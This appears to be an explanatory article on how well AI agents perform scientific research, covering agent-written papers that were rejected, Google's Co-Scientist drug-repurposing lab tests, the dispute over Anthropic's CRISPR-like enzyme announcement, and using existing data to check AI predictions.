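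The agents interpreted their experimental results poorly. They tested their hypotheses on small data sets, often artificial or hand-picked, and dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. One of the personas paper's original authors said that agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Both agents finished with more than half of their token budget unused.

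A cheap early test saves much less money if it rejects most of the ideas that would work. Suppose a $200 pilot passes 80% of the ideas that would work and 10% of those that wouldn't. In the example with a 1% hit rate and full tests at $5,000, finding a working idea then costs about $92,000 on average instead of $500,000. If the pilot passes only 20% of the working ideas, the cost rises to about $350,000. Nobody knows whether any hypothesis the agents dropped was right, because their pilots were too small to tell.

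Better feedback might not have helped, because the agents didn't make good use of the feedback they had. A separate copy of the model reviewed the drafts, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The reviewer's quality is also unclear, since both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

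Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and got similar results. This agent did find a real data set, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had only a few hundred dollars left when it began writing.

Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed, since agents that succeed well over half the time could still fail twice. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the study's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The records of what the agents did are stronger evidence than the grades, but only about the models tested. The study couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, and newer models have come out since.

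### Hypotheses in biology

Google's Co-Scientist generates and ranks scientific hypotheses using several copies of the Gemini model with different roles. Some copies propose hypotheses, others criticise them, and others compare them in pairs and rewrite the better ones. Each hypothesis has an Elo rating, as in chess, which rises when it beats another. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) found in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* that the ratings kept rising as the system used more computing on 203 research goals. But a model decides which hypothesis wins each comparison, so higher ratings needn't mean that more of the hypotheses are true.

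They therefore tested some hypotheses in the laboratory. Co-Scientist searched 2,300 approved drugs for new uses against 34 types of cancer. Cancer specialists reviewed its 30 top-ranked candidates for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, and chose five to test. Three inhibited leukaemia cells. In a harder test, the system proposed drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence that they were effective against this cancer. The specialists chose three of these, and one worked.

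| Task | Hypotheses tested | Hypotheses that worked in cells |
|---|---|---|
| Approved drugs against leukaemia | 5, from the top 30 | 3 |
| Drugs with no earlier evidence against leukaemia | 3 | 1 |
| Drug combinations against leukaemia | 7 | mostly in one cell line, mixed results in another |
| Targets for treating liver fibrosis | 3 | 2 |

These success rates are far above the 1% in the earlier example, but they come from a few candidates that a system ranked and specialists then picked. With three successes in five, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%. Nobody tested the other 25 candidates or a random selection of drugs, so we can't tell from these results how much the ranking raised the hit rate. Some earlier evidence also supported the three drugs that worked in the first test.

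Success in these tests was also limited. KIRA6, the successful drug in the harder test, inhibited one line of leukaemia cells at about one-eighteenth of the dose needed for non-cancerous control cells, but two other leukaemia lines took a higher dose than the control cells. Gottweis and colleagues warn that success in cells doesn't guarantee that a drug will be safe and effective in patients. Tests on cells are therefore another imperfect check, and the next test, in animals or patients, costs far more.

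In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) compared three drug targets for liver scarring suggested by Co-Scientist with two that one of the scientists had chosen from the literature. They tested the drugs on tiny liver-like structures grown from human stem cells. Co-Scientist's targets were all proteins that affect which genes are active, and drugs against two of them reduced scarring without harming the cells. One of these drugs, vorinostat, is already approved as a cancer treatment. Neither of the scientist's targets worked. If exactly two of the five targets were going to work, both would be on Co-Scientist's list by chance 30% of the time. The comparison is encouraging, but much too small to show that the system chooses better than a scientist.

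Co-Scientist's results also came from more than generating many ideas and keeping the best. The system repeatedly criticized and revised its ideas, a process Gottweis and colleagues contrast with brute-force generation, and scientists guided it and chose what to test.

### The dispute over an enzyme system

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced a discovery that relied more on volume. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Claude found the system with "only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists have adapted to edit genes, also first attracted attention as an odd repeating pattern in DNA.

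Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Anthropic's biologists asked for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In 21 hours, 950 agents searched a huge database of DNA sequences and picked out 3,500 of these enzymes, which the company narrowed to the 20 most compelling. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme. Anthropic says this kind of analysis could take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

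The search had no specific target, since any interesting enzyme would have counted as a success. A computer can also easily confirm that a sequence contains a pattern, but finding out what the enzyme system does takes laboratory work. Anthropic says the system's function is still unknown. Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota who wasn't involved, called the results very interesting but said they don't demonstrate gene editing.

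A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his unpublished research contained essentially the same finding. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a report in Russian, adds that he first found the enzymes in 2022 and had uploaded drafts of his thesis and manuscripts. He worries that Anthropic used this material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations, that its molecular biologists cannot access them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

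If Anthropic is right, its agents independently found in less than a day something that a specialist had been studying for four years, which would be good evidence for the value of searching widely. If Mestre's drafts influenced the model, the number of agents explains much less of the result. No published evidence settles the question. Repeating the search with an older model wouldn't help much, because Mestre had worked with Claude constantly for three years, and a model trained before that would probably be too weak for a fair comparison.

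### Existing data in place of new experiments

Some ideas can be tested without a new experiment because someone has already collected the data. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* describes one such case. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz gave GPT-5 Pro unpublished measurements of T cells, a type of immune cell, after brief treatment with a compound that blocks the breakdown of sugar. The model predicted that briefly treating T cells with the compound while engineering them to attack cancer would make them better at killing it. Unutmaz's laboratory had already tested this but had not published the result, so he could confirm the prediction.

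This test required that someone had already run the right experiment and that the model had not read the result. Co-Scientist passed a similar test when its top-ranked hypothesis about how certain pieces of DNA spread between bacterial species matched another group's unpublished finding. Such cases are evidence that a model can make good predictions, but they don't save the cost of an experiment, because the laboratory has already run it. A single correct prediction can also be luck, especially when the model only has to predict whether a treatment helps.

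Old results would be more useful for testing a ranking before anyone relies on it. Suppose a laboratory has 2,000 unpublished results, of which 20 are hits. A ranking no better than chance would put about two hits in the top tenth of the list, while one that triples the hit rate there would put about six. The laboratory could check this for the price of running the model, then decide whether to use the ranking to choose new tests, which cost $5,000 each.

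Published data are easier to get but harder to use as a fair test, because the model may have learned the outcome in training. Checking many ideas against them also produces many false successes, as happens when an imperfect reviewer checks many proofs. If 10 of 1,000 ideas are right, a statistical test that detects 80% of the right ones and wrongly accepts 5% of the others passes about 58, of which only eight are right. If a second, independent set of data exists, testing those 58 against it would remove most of the wrong ones.

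Often no existing data can answer the question. Surveys record what people eat, so a model could check whether people who eat a lot of broccoli and peanut butter get cancer less often. But those people may also differ in income, exercise or smoking, and the survey can't show whether the diet would cure someone who is already ill. The data on the enzyme system are limited in a similar way. According to The Insider, Mestre says his group identified RNA molecules associated with the enzymes by analysing data from a 2022 experiment. Anthropic says its AI found the same data by itself. The data helped reveal parts of the system, but neither group has used them to establish what the system does.
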